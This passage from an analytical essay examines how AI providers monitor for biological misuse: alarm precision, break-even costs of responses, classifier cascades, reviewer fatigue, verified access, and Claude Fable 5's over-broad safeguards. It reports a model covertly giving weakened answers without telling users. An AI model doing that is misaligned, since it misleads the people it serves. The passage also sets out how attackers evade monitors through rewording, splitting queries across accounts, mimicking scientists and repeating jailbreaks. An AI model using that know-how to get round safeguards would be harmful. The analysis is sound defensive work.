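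The conclusion changes if attackers mix in harmless queries. If ten of an attacker's 30 queries were hazardous, three alarms would not be unusual, and the probability that a user with three alarms is an attacker would be about 19%. The provider's response therefore has to depend on both the number of alarms and how it expects attackers to behave.

The waiting-time policies described earlier take into account the pattern of signals over time. The intrusion-detection paper derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which accounts for the choices still to come, and offers its simplified version because the best policy is often hard to implement.

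A classic result by the statistician Abraham Wald, which Khilar applies to groups of accounts, gives an idea of how long a provider might have to wait. If harmless users trigger alarms at rate f and attackers at rate d, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D queries, with D = d · ln(d/f) + (1 − d) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − f))

to catch an attacker while wrongly flagging a share α of harmless users. D measures how much an average query from an attacker reveals. With α at one in 2 million and d at 50%, telling an attacker from an ordinary user with f at 0.05% takes about five queries. Telling the same attacker from a virologist with f at 20% takes about 65, which could be most of the kind of project that Anthropic describes. If the attacker triggers alarms no more often than the virologist does, D is zero and waiting does not help at all.

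Waiting for a third alarm also gives an attacker time to collect answers. At a 50% detection rate, the third alarm comes on average with the sixth hazardous query, so the attacker will have received about three answers that raised no alarm. That may be acceptable if a project needs dozens of answers, but not if one answer removes the main obstacle.

### Work spread over several accounts

An attacker can evade a per-account rule by opening more accounts. If they send 30 hazardous queries through 15 accounts, two from each, no account can reach three alarms. With ten accounts and three queries from each, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets flagged, but most of the others would stay open. Isak and Dressman assume one account per attacker and suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to vary between accounts, such as payment information, devices or internet addresses.

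Khilar studied what a provider can do if those links fail and attackers are copying a model by collecting its answers. The tests added 50 coordinated accounts to logs of real ChatGPT conversations, each sending no more queries than a typical user. Monitors that checked each account separately caught essentially none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose queries were unusual when taken together caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%.

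Those campaigns were large and conspicuous, sending about 1,640 queries a week in total from 14–50% of the accounts under observation. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that kept false alarms near its target and still caught the campaigns. Fifty accounts out of 100,000 would be a share of only 0.05%. Someone who needed only a few dozen answers about a pathogen would leave far less evidence than these campaigns did.

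Harmless groups also caused false alarms, as harmless specialists did. When Khilar simulated users who ran a standard mathematics test on the model from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for real copying. Knowing that some of a campaign's accounts were linked helped a great deal. Starting from 30% of the accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of them, although it was given the campaign's size and a threshold chosen with hindsight.

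The reverse problem arises when many people share one account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per query, a company that sends 10,000 harmless queries a month would trigger five false alarms on average and have an 88% chance of triggering at least three. The alarm limit for an account therefore needs to depend on how many queries it sends.

*Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes another defence against model copying, shows how close heavy users can come to such a limit. The defence is triggered when a suspicion score that builds up over a session reaches 0.6. In simulated sessions of 50 queries, no harmless user reached the limit, but the top 5% of users cramming for an exam scored 0.57 or more. One part of the score depends only on the number of queries and grows from 0.07 at the 50th query to 0.35 at the 250th, so a student who kept going could cross the limit without asking anything more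 suspicious.

### The privacy cost of longer records

A provider can add up only the alarms it has recorded. If it kept only the date and score of each alarm, the records would reveal little about the user, but a reviewer would have no text to read when an account reached the limit. Magnet requires the model's answers from every conversation, including those that raised no alarm at the time.

Anthropic's position on such records changed during 2026. In its February report, the company gave less priority to reviewing chemical and biological traffic after the fact because it had not found this "actionable enough". It later required data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, even for organisations that had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which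 an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping that one gets through.

Anthropic later dropped the data retention requirement after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, accepted the security argument but found it difficult to use models that came with the requirement. Exempting large companies leaves a gap, since Anthropic said that some misuse involved stolen customer credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic plans to have these companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead. OpenAI has previewed a system meant to spot misuse spread across many requests without its staff reading the prompts.

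Where a provider does keep records, how long it keeps them matters. Mishcon de Reya gives Anthropic's retention period for Fable as 30 days, while the projects in Anthropic's threat model may last for months. An attacker who spread 30 hazardous queries evenly over six months would send about five in any 30-day period. At a detection rate of 50%, the chance of reaching three alarms in any one period would be 50%. If the provider could count all 30 queries together, reaching three alarms would be nearly certain.

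## What an alarm triggers and how precise it must be

How precise a monitor must be depends on how the provider responds to its alarms. The provider can run a second classifier, send the request to a less capable model, refuse it, have a person read the exchange, ban the user or notify the authorities. A false alarm that only triggers a second classifier wastes a fraction of a cent, but one that gets a vaccine researcher reported could lead to a police investigation.

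### The break-even rule

Let B be the harm that the provider averts, on average, by acting on a correct alarm, and let K be the cost of acting on a false one. A share P of the alarms are correct and 1 − P are false, so acting on them does more good than harm when

P · B > (1 − P) · K

or, as a ratio,

B / K > (1 − P) / P

At a precision of 50%, the harm averted by a true alarm only has to exceed the harm done by one false alarm. At 10% it has to exceed the harm done by 9 false alarms, at 1% by 99, and at 0.2% by 499. A precision of 0.2% is the highest possible in the running example when a monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges.

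B is easy to overestimate because the damage of a catastrophe must be multiplied by two small probabilities: the chance that this exchange would have led to one, and the chance that the response to the alarm prevents it. A refusal prevents nothing if the attacker rewords the request and gets the answer a minute later.

In a passage of its August 2026 risk report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. That would put the damage from the event itself at roughly tens of trillions of dollars. Anthropic's estimates of the risk that someone makes and uses a novel weapon on this scale range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and Mowshowitz considers even the high end too low.

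If such a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage, and every one would depend on the running example's 100 hazardous exchanges a day, then stopping one exchange would be worth between about $1,400 and $550,000. This assumes too large a role for the exchanges, because attackers have other sources of help. But the damage figure may be too low, because Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

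The next table applies the rule at both ends of this range. The costs of a false alarm are invented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed if B = $550,000 | Precision needed if B = $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | $0.001 | 1 in 550 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Fallback to a weaker model | $1 | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Refusal | $5 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 280 |
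| Human review | $10 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Ban | $500 | 1 in 1,100 | 26% |
| Report to the authorities | $10,000 | 1.8% | 88% |

A precision of 1 in 500 is enough for a second classifier or a fallback at any value of B in the range, but never for a report. It justifies refusals only if B is above about $2,500, human review only above $5,000, and bans only above $250,000.

The table does not account for differences in how effective the responses are. A fallback averts only the harm that the original model could have contributed beyond what the fallback model could. A ban also stops the user's later requests, unless the user opens another account. A second classifier or a human reviewer averts no harm alone, so their value depends on what the provider does with their verdicts.

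Appeals give some idea of how precise real bans are. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000 appealed bans, or 3.3%. If wrongly banned users are at least as likely to appeal as others, and Anthropic decides appeals correctly, at most about a tenth of the 2026 bans were mistaken. That error rate would easily pass the break-even test, but these bans cover every kind of violation, and many violations are far easier to establish than misuse of biology.

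Providers send large numbers of reports to authorities mainly where they can be almost certain. Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports come from matches with known abuse material, and a classifier that recognises new material contributed only 2,018 in the first half of 2026. A monitor's alarm about biology is not based on such a match, so it can start an investigation but could hardly justify a report.

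### Cascades with independent and correlated errors

A cascade lets an imprecise monitor trigger only the cheapest response in the table. Both classifiers have to flag an exchange before anything happens to the user, so the combined rates are

d = d₁ · d₂ and f = f₁ · f₂

These formulas are correct if d₂ and f₂ are the second classifier's rates on the exchanges that the first one passes on. A developer who instead uses rates measured on ordinary traffic is assuming that the two classifiers err independently. If their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the combined false positive rate is

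f = f₁ · f₂ + ρ · √(f₁(1 − f₁) · f₂(1 − f₂))

Suppose the first classifier sends 5.5% of harmless exchanges to the second, about the share that Anthropic's probe escalates, and the second flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless traffic. Suppose also that each catches 95% of hazardous exchanges and that their misses are independent. Both classifiers then flag about 90 of the 100 hazardous exchanges a day in the running example.

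| Correlation of false alarms | False alarms a day | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 1.6% | 61 |
| 0.01 | 12,700 | 0.7% | 141 |
| 0.05 | 41,500 | 0.2% | 461 |
| 0.13, the highest possible | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,100 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would look negligible in most studies, multiplies the false alarms here by more than seven. At the highest possible correlation, the first classifier sends the second every harmless exchange that the second would flag, so it saves computation but prevents no false alarms. Some correlation is likely in practice, because a virologist's question is difficult for any classifier.

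Misses that coincide have the opposite effect. The cascade misses an exchange if either classifier does, so if both missed the same five hazardous exchanges, it would catch 95 a day instead of 90.

The first classifier's threshold can be very low. Sending another million exchanges a day to the second classifier would cost $1,000, at a tenth of a cent each. That would be worth paying for one additional catch a day, even at the low value of $1,400 per catch, as long as the second classifier raised few additional false alarms.

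### Cost and information measures from intrusion detection

Intrusion-detection researchers built the same reasoning into formal measures in the 2000s. Gaffney and Ulvila (2001), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors*, treated the detector as an adviser whose advice the operator may ignore. With C for the ratio B/K and costs counted in false alarms, their expected cost per exchange is

min[C · π · (1 − d), (1 − π)(1 − f)] + min[C · π · d, (1 − π) · f]

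The first bracket covers exchanges without an alarm, and the second covers exchanges with one. In each, the operator either does nothing or responds, whichever has the lower expected loss. Responding to alarms has the lower expected loss when C · π · d exceeds (1 − π) · f, which is the break-even rule again. Otherwise, the best policy is to switch the detector off.

Suppose a monitor in the running example catches 90 of the 100 hazardous exchanges each day and raises 50,000 false alarms, and each undetected hazardous exchange does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the daily total without a monitor is 100,000 units. With the monitor, the ten misses add 10,000 units and the false alarms add 50,000, so the monitor reduces the daily total by 40,000.

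A threshold can pass this test and still be too low. Suppose that 80 of the correct alarms are among the 10,080 highest scores. Responding only to those would save 80,000 − 10,000 = 70,000 units, more than responding to every alarm, because the remaining alarms include only ten correct ones, with 4,000 false alarms for each. A provider should therefore check the precision of the alarms just above the threshold, which is lower than the average for all alarms.

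Nobody knows B with much confidence, and some researchers wanted a measure that did without it. Gu and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, proposed the share of the uncertainty about an event that the detector removes:

C_ID = I(X; Y) / H(X)

X indicates whether the exchange is hazardous, and Y indicates whether the monitor raises an alarm. A useless detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the running example, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.05% false positive rate scores 0.44, although its precision is 0.18%. A monitor that detects 45% of hazardous exchanges, with a false positive rate of 9 in 100 million, has a precision of 83% but scores only 0.41.

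The two monitors are almost equally good by this measure, and in a sense that is right, because an alarm that raises the probability of misuse from one in a million to one in 550 is very informative. But a provider could ban users based on only the second monitor's alarms, so choosing which monitor to run requires a measure that includes the consequences of errors.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) compared such measures in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* and suggested a graph that plots detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. A provider with several responses to choose from can mark the precision each one needs and read off what share of hazardous exchanges the monitor would catch at that setting.

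### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a provider deliberately choosing very low precision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model on 9 June with safeguards "tuned conservatively" that would sometimes catch harmless requests. When a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, across all the subjects the safeguards covered.

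In biology, the classifier did little more than filter by topic. Anthropic later said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Complaints followed quickly, but the loudest were about a different restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had expected this to affect 0.03% of traffic. It apologised within about a day and made the restriction visible. A hidden response has a higher K than a visible one, because users who get a poor answer don't know that they should rephrase the question or use another tool.

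The biology and cybersecurity fallbacks were visible from the start, but they triggered too often. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Users also reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

The consequences of a false alarm differed between products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt went automatically to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own apps, whereas developers using the model through its API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The same classifier, at the same threshold, therefore triggered responses that belong in two rows of the break-even table.

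On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules defining permitted and forbidden content, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and produced new training data from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

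Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, instead describes the 85% as a fall in alarms on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The fall in total fallbacks could then be smaller. For example, if such requests made up 80% of the original fallbacks and nothing else changed, an 85% drop among them would reduce the total by 68%.

If the total did fall by 85%, and the new classifier still catches everything it is meant to catch, then at most 15% of the launch classifier's fallbacks were correct, even by Anthropic's broad definition, which counts a legitimate virologist's dual-use question as a correct alarm. Its precision at finding people who meant harm must have been far lower.

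Anthropic gives no figure for the effect on detection, saying only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Whether the change was an improvement could depend on that figure. Suppose that 1% of the running example's traffic concerns biology, so that the launch classifier flagged about a million exchanges a day and the new one flags 150,000, and that the number of hazardous exchanges caught fell from 99 to 95. The provider would have avoided 850,000 false alarms but missed four more hazardous exchanges. If each fallback costs $1, the change saves $212,500 per additional missed exchange, which is an excellent trade if B is $1,400 and a bad one if B is $550,000. If detection did not fall, the change was a clear gain whatever B is.

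Developers can also reduce alarms by flagging fewer activities. After the September update to the cybersecurity safeguards, users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction did not come from the classifier getting better at telling attackers from defenders.

False alarms also measurably reduce a model's usefulness. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fire on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, false alarms made Fable fail about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos, the unrestricted model, could solve. Test tasks are harder and more technical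 than most requests, so false alarms probably affect ordinary users less.

paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break ran on the fallback model. This is a reminder that the weaker model still needs safeguards of its own. Anthropic's Opus models have long had a narrower classifier aimed at known biological weapons, and a provider that combines the two gets a sensible gradation: a broad, imprecise alarm costs the user some quality, and only a narrower one costs the user the answer.

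### Verified access for scientists

If a provider can identify which of its users are life scientists, it can remove them from the pool it screens for attackers. No classifier can reliably distinguish their questions from an attacker's without information from outside the conversation.

This helps in the earlier example with 100 million accounts, where the provider flagged accounts with three alarms in 30 queries. The flagged accounts belonged to 100 attackers, 9,560 virologists and 50 other people.

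| Virologists verified and moved | Flagged accounts that belong to attackers | Value of B that justifies a $500 ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $48,000 |
| 90% | 9% | $5,000 |
| 99% | 41% | $730 |
| All | 67% | $250 |

Moving all the virologists out raises precision for single queries only from 0.096% to 0.1%, because they caused just 60,000 of about 1.56 million alarms on queries. Verification helps most late in the process, after other filters have removed the easy cases and most of the remaining cases come from specialists.

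Anthropic had exempted some users from its classifiers well before Fable. Its February 2026 risk report describes a manual vetting process that allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and other users a few hundred more. The report also describes a separate arrangement for holders of US security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation.

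Scientists waited longer for access to the strongest models. In August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. This programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and keeps the safeguards for other subjects. In September it was open only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that later model as also available to vetted organisations through verification programmes.

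Exemptions also give attackers a target. The February report considers it unlikely but not implausible that an attacker would pass the vetting or take over a verified customer's access key. One stolen key among 10,000 exemptions would make the base rate in the verified pool 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate among all accounts in the example. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring how verified customers use its models and searches for leaked keys. A provider that stopped monitoring customers after verifying them would remove its safeguards from the accounts that an attacker would gain most from using.

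Verification also disadvantages some honest users. A graduate student in a country outside the programme, or a researcher at a small company with no compliance department, may be as legitimate as anyone at a pharmaceutical firm but much less able to prove it. These people stay in the screened pool and continue to trigger false alarms.

### Human review

Provider staff who read flagged exchanges can use judgement that a classifier lacks, but there are few of them. If each exchange takes ten minutes to review, the 50,000 alarms a day in the running example would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

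When Axelsson wrote in 1999, nobody had studied alarm fatigue in computer security. Researchers have since studied it in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks and sort through alarms. Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2015) spent six months studying one company's centre for *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, and linked burnout to poor judgement and high staff turnover. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts, who attributed most alarms to what the paper calls benign triggers. In these cases the tool had correctly detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, which an analyst who knew the organisation could often supply.

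A virologist's question is a benign trigger in this sense. But while a company's analysts can ask a colleague in person about an alarm, a provider's reviewer has only a transcript and perhaps an email address.

Even rested, careful reviewers overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists. They added test cases to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. The radiologists missed 12% of them in a session where half of the cases were positive.

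The size of the effect may differ between reading conversations and searching pictures. If it is similar, low precision would both fill the reviewers' day with false alarms and make them more likely to dismiss correct ones. If a monitor flagged 90 of 100 hazardous exchanges and reviewers missed 30% of those, only 63 would be caught. A precision of 0.2% is also well below the lowest rate that Wolfe and colleagues tested.

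Providers can filter alarms before they reach reviewers, which raises the precision of the review queue. They can also mix known hazardous cases into the queue, as airport security services do with images of fictitious weapons. This keeps reviewers used to finding hazards and lets providers measure how many they miss.

Anthropic filters heavily when it monitors its own staff's use of AI agents for signs that the models are misbehaving. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. The monitor in the running example would raise 350,000 alarms a week. Sampling is part of how Anthropic keeps the number down, but it can miss incidents. The incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of risk from misaligned models all occurred in a category of traffic of which it monitored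 0.2%, so an isolated event there had a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, however good the monitor was.

### The decision to give less weight to offline monitoring

Offline monitoring means analysing exchanges after the user has received the answers. When Anthropic first introduced its stronger protections in May 2025, it planned to use offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in circulation and to measure how often people discovered new ones. Because no user is waiting for the result, an offline classifier can be larger and slower than a real-time one, and therefore more accurate.

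By the February 2026 report, Anthropic had given the measure less priority because it had not found it actionable enough. The report's public version gives no figures for alarms, precision or reviewers' time.

The break-even rule suggests a reason. By the time an offline alarm sounds, the user has the answer, so B shrinks to whatever the provider can still prevent, such as the rest of a long project. K grows because the main remaining responses are human review, bans and reports, which all need far higher precision than a fallback. An offline monitor might be several times more precise than a live one and still fall below the break-even precision.

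One large offline review did produce a usable result. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the biological classifiers and the record of alarms for about 50,000 contractors who were rating Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later searched for misuse by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent over those eleven months.

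Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people Anthropic had asked to attack the model, and 62 from other users. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations had possible dual uses.

The search worked because Anthropic could explain 95% of the alarms by looking at who had sent the messages. Verification offers the same advantage in advance. At a similar alarm rate on public traffic, the provider in the running example would get about 900 flagged transcripts a day, with no list of authorised testers to check them against. The conclusion that nothing bad happened also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

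Later documents do not give offline monitoring of biological misuse the role it had before. Mowshowitz found that the August report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier ones. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring had expanded to most of the remaining internal use of the company's advanced agents, but the company uses that monitoring to look for misbehaving models rather than malicious customers.

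For customer use, Anthropic's safety roadmap of October 2026 sets a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Automated investigation would cost much less than $10 a case and would avoid reviewer fatigue, so it could handle alarms that are too imprecise for human reviewers. Its findings would still need to be correct before anyone used them to ban a user.

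### Whether to block broadly

Anthropic's argument for broad blocking depends on B being large. If a single hazardous exchange could contribute to a catastrophe, a provider can accept thousands of false alarms to stop it, and a fallback limits the harm of each one because the user still gets an answer from a good model. Broad blocking also makes the classifier's task easier, because recognising that a request concerns virology is much simpler than judging whether it is dangerous. It can also catch requests that an attacker has disguised as ordinary research. Finally, the provider cannot take back an answer it should not have given, but it can release a model early with broad blocking and narrow what it blocks as it learns.

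Critics can accept the rule but dispute the numbers. K is an average, so a few very costly false alarms can dominate it. Suppose 99 of every 100 false alarms annoy a student, at a cost of $1 each, but the hundredth delays a drug project and costs $10,000. The average is about $101, and the precision needed for a fallback at the low value of B rises from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 15.

False alarms could delay useful research. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, across 12 targets, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged in August that the company's most capable model blocked life science research tasks. In June, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* had noted that Anthropic was promoting Fable as a tool for drug discovery while its safeguards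 sent questions about biological research to an older model.

B may also be smaller than it looks. Blocking a request prevents harm only if the attacker cannot get equivalent help elsewhere, and ai.rud.is considers at least one freely available model, GLM 5.3, to be as capable as Mythos 5. If that were true in biology, Fable's safeguards would mostly inconvenience honest users. Anthropic, however, concluded from its own tests that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That will stop being true as competitors catch up, so a provider that blocks broadly has to keep checking it.

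A very broad alarm is also nearly useless for anything except blocking. If it fires on every question about cell division, it can't help a reviewer choose which exchanges to read or a provider choose which accounts to watch. This favors setting several thresholds on one score, with a low one for the fallback and much higher ones for review and bans. With the rates used above, a fallback passes the break-even test even when only one alarm in 1,400 is correct. For Fable at launch, that supports broad blocking of the general public as a temporary measure, but not leaving professional biologists on the weaker model once the provider can verify them. They bear most of the burden, and their work is the main benefit that the safeguards hold back.

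## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

A monitor's false positive rate stays roughly where the provider measured it, because harmless users have no reason to change how they write. The detection rate is less stable, because attackers choose their requests after the provider has switched the monitor on and can reword any that trigger an alarm. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore applies to attackers who make no effort to avoid the monitor. Research has shown that attackers can evade activation monitors as well as monitors that read text.

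### Plain and rewritten attacks

Kramár and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They had a language model rewrite each request from their test of short cyberattacks, and used an automated grader to check that the replies were still harmful.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
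| Same probe, different scoring rule | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared equal on plain attacks, but the probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini did. Tests with known jailbreaks are an equally poor guide to performance on rewritten attacks, since the probe missed fewer attacks with those jailbreaks than without them. Changing the scoring rule nearly halved the probe's misses on rewritten attacks but raised false alarms on hard negatives from 6.7% to 12.8%.

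The 42.5% comes from one automated rewrite of each request. A procedure that retried with feedback did not do significantly better, though skilled people might. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible.

A provider that watches only its alarms might not notice that attackers have switched from plain to rewritten attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the switch lowers the selected probe's precision only from 1.3% to 0.8%, but the probe misses five times as many attacks.

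### Careless, persistent and expert attackers

Careless attackers make little effort to hide what they want. Persistent attackers keep rewording their requests or try published jailbreaks. Experts study the safeguards and develop new ways around them. The next table uses the selected probe's detection rate on plain attacks for careless attackers and its rate on rewritten attacks for persistent ones. The other figures are invented.

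| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Detection rate | Relative harm each could do with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80% | 91% | 1 |
| Persistent | 18% | 58% | 100 |
| Expert | 2% | 10% | 5,000 |

The monitor catches 83% of these attackers:

0.80 × 0.91 + 0.18 × 0.58 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83

Weighting each group by the harm it could do gives a very different answer:

(0.80 × 1 × 0.91 + 0.18 × 100 × 0.58 + 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.02 × 5,000) ≈ 0.18

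The same monitor therefore stops only 18% of the potential harm.

The result depends heavily on the 5,000, and there is a good argument for a lower number. People who can defeat safeguards may know nothing about pathogens, and trained virologists may need little help from a model. If the model's help let each expert do only 50 times as much harm as a careless attacker, the monitor would stop 57% of the harm. But skill at evasion can spread. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with no harmful aims may find and share jailbreaks, which a novice can then use.

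Test sets built from past cases hide how often the monitor misses experts, because they include few of the experts it missed. In this example, one attacker in 50 is an expert, compared with only about one in 400 of the attackers the monitor catches. Anthropic makes the related point that, in its biology cases, openly stated malicious intent is often a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

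An attacker can succeed through repeated attempts without much skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, not just monitors. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

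Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each failure raises an alarm and the provider closes an account after the third. The chance of success before the account is closed is 16% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower one, so the attacker would need about 6 or 24 accounts on average. How much this slows an attacker depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

### Blending in with harmless users

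Intrusion-detection researchers have long studied attackers who make their activity resemble normal use. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) analyses a game in which a defender must tell a spy from a spammer. The spammer mainly attacks the mail server, but also attacks the file server in a known random pattern. The spy targets the file server and chooses how often to attack it. The defender classifies an intruder as a spy if the number of attacks on the file server passes a threshold.

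A spy who always made the same number of attacks would be easy to catch, because the defender could set the threshold just below that number. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the spy copies the spammer's distribution over a limited range. If that range covers 80% of the spammer's usual behaviour, a spy is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely as a spammer to make any given number of attacks within it, so observing that number gives the defender almost no evidence about which one is attacking.

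Someone seeking hazardous biology can best hide by resembling working scientists, and the closer the resemblance, the less an alarm reveals about whether the user is an attacker. But *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, a 2019 survey, notes that a strict threshold forces attackers to give up some effectiveness to stay hidden, though it also causes more false alarms.

The defender in the spy game also benefits from picking its threshold at random from a set that includes some very high ones. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) summarises similar work that found random thresholds may force attackers to use less efficient attacks. A provider could apply a much stricter threshold to a random tenth of exchanges. An attacker who needed 30 exchanges would have a 96% chance of facing it at least once. If the strict threshold flagged 1% of traffic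 and the ordinary one 0.05%, the overall flag rate would nearly triple, to 0.145%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many disguised requests the stricter threshold catches.

### When a detector deters attackers

A monitor can also prevent attacks by discouraging people from trying, but it does not always have this effect. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, modelled a firm and its users as players in a game and found that an intrusion detector can sometimes increase hacking. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, give the condition for deterrence. If a hacker gains μ from an intrusion and pays a penalty β when caught, the detector deters hacking only if

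d ≥ μ / β

A detector can backfire. Suppose that investigating a user costs the firm a tenth of what it saves by catching a hacker. Without a detector, investigation is worthwhile only if at least 10% of users hack, and in the model hacking settles at that level. Suppose the firm then adds a detector with a 5% false positive rate, and the gain from hacking is half the penalty, which makes the critical detection rate 50%. With a detection rate of 90%, hacking falls to 0.6%. With a detection rate of 40%, it rises to 15%, because the firm is less willing to investigate when there is no alarm and hackers exploit this. The weaker detector still helps the firm choose whom to investigate, but the increase in hacking outweighs that benefit. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* likewise attributes a detector's positive value to deterrence, not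 to better detection alone.

Model providers usually have only weak penalties. If an answer is worth $1,000 to an attacker and losing an account costs $100, μ/β is 10, and no detection rate can be that high. A monitor that blocks the answer has an advantage over the detector in the model, because it takes away the gain as well. An attempt then stops paying when

d ≥ μ / (μ + β) = 1,000 / 1,100 ≈ 91%

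The selected probe barely reaches this rate on plain attacks and falls far short on rewritten ones. It might therefore deter only people who would not bother to rewrite a request. Reporting attackers to the authorities would raise the penalty, but that requires very precise alarms, and someone planning mass murder may not care about the penalty.

### Attackers who move to another model

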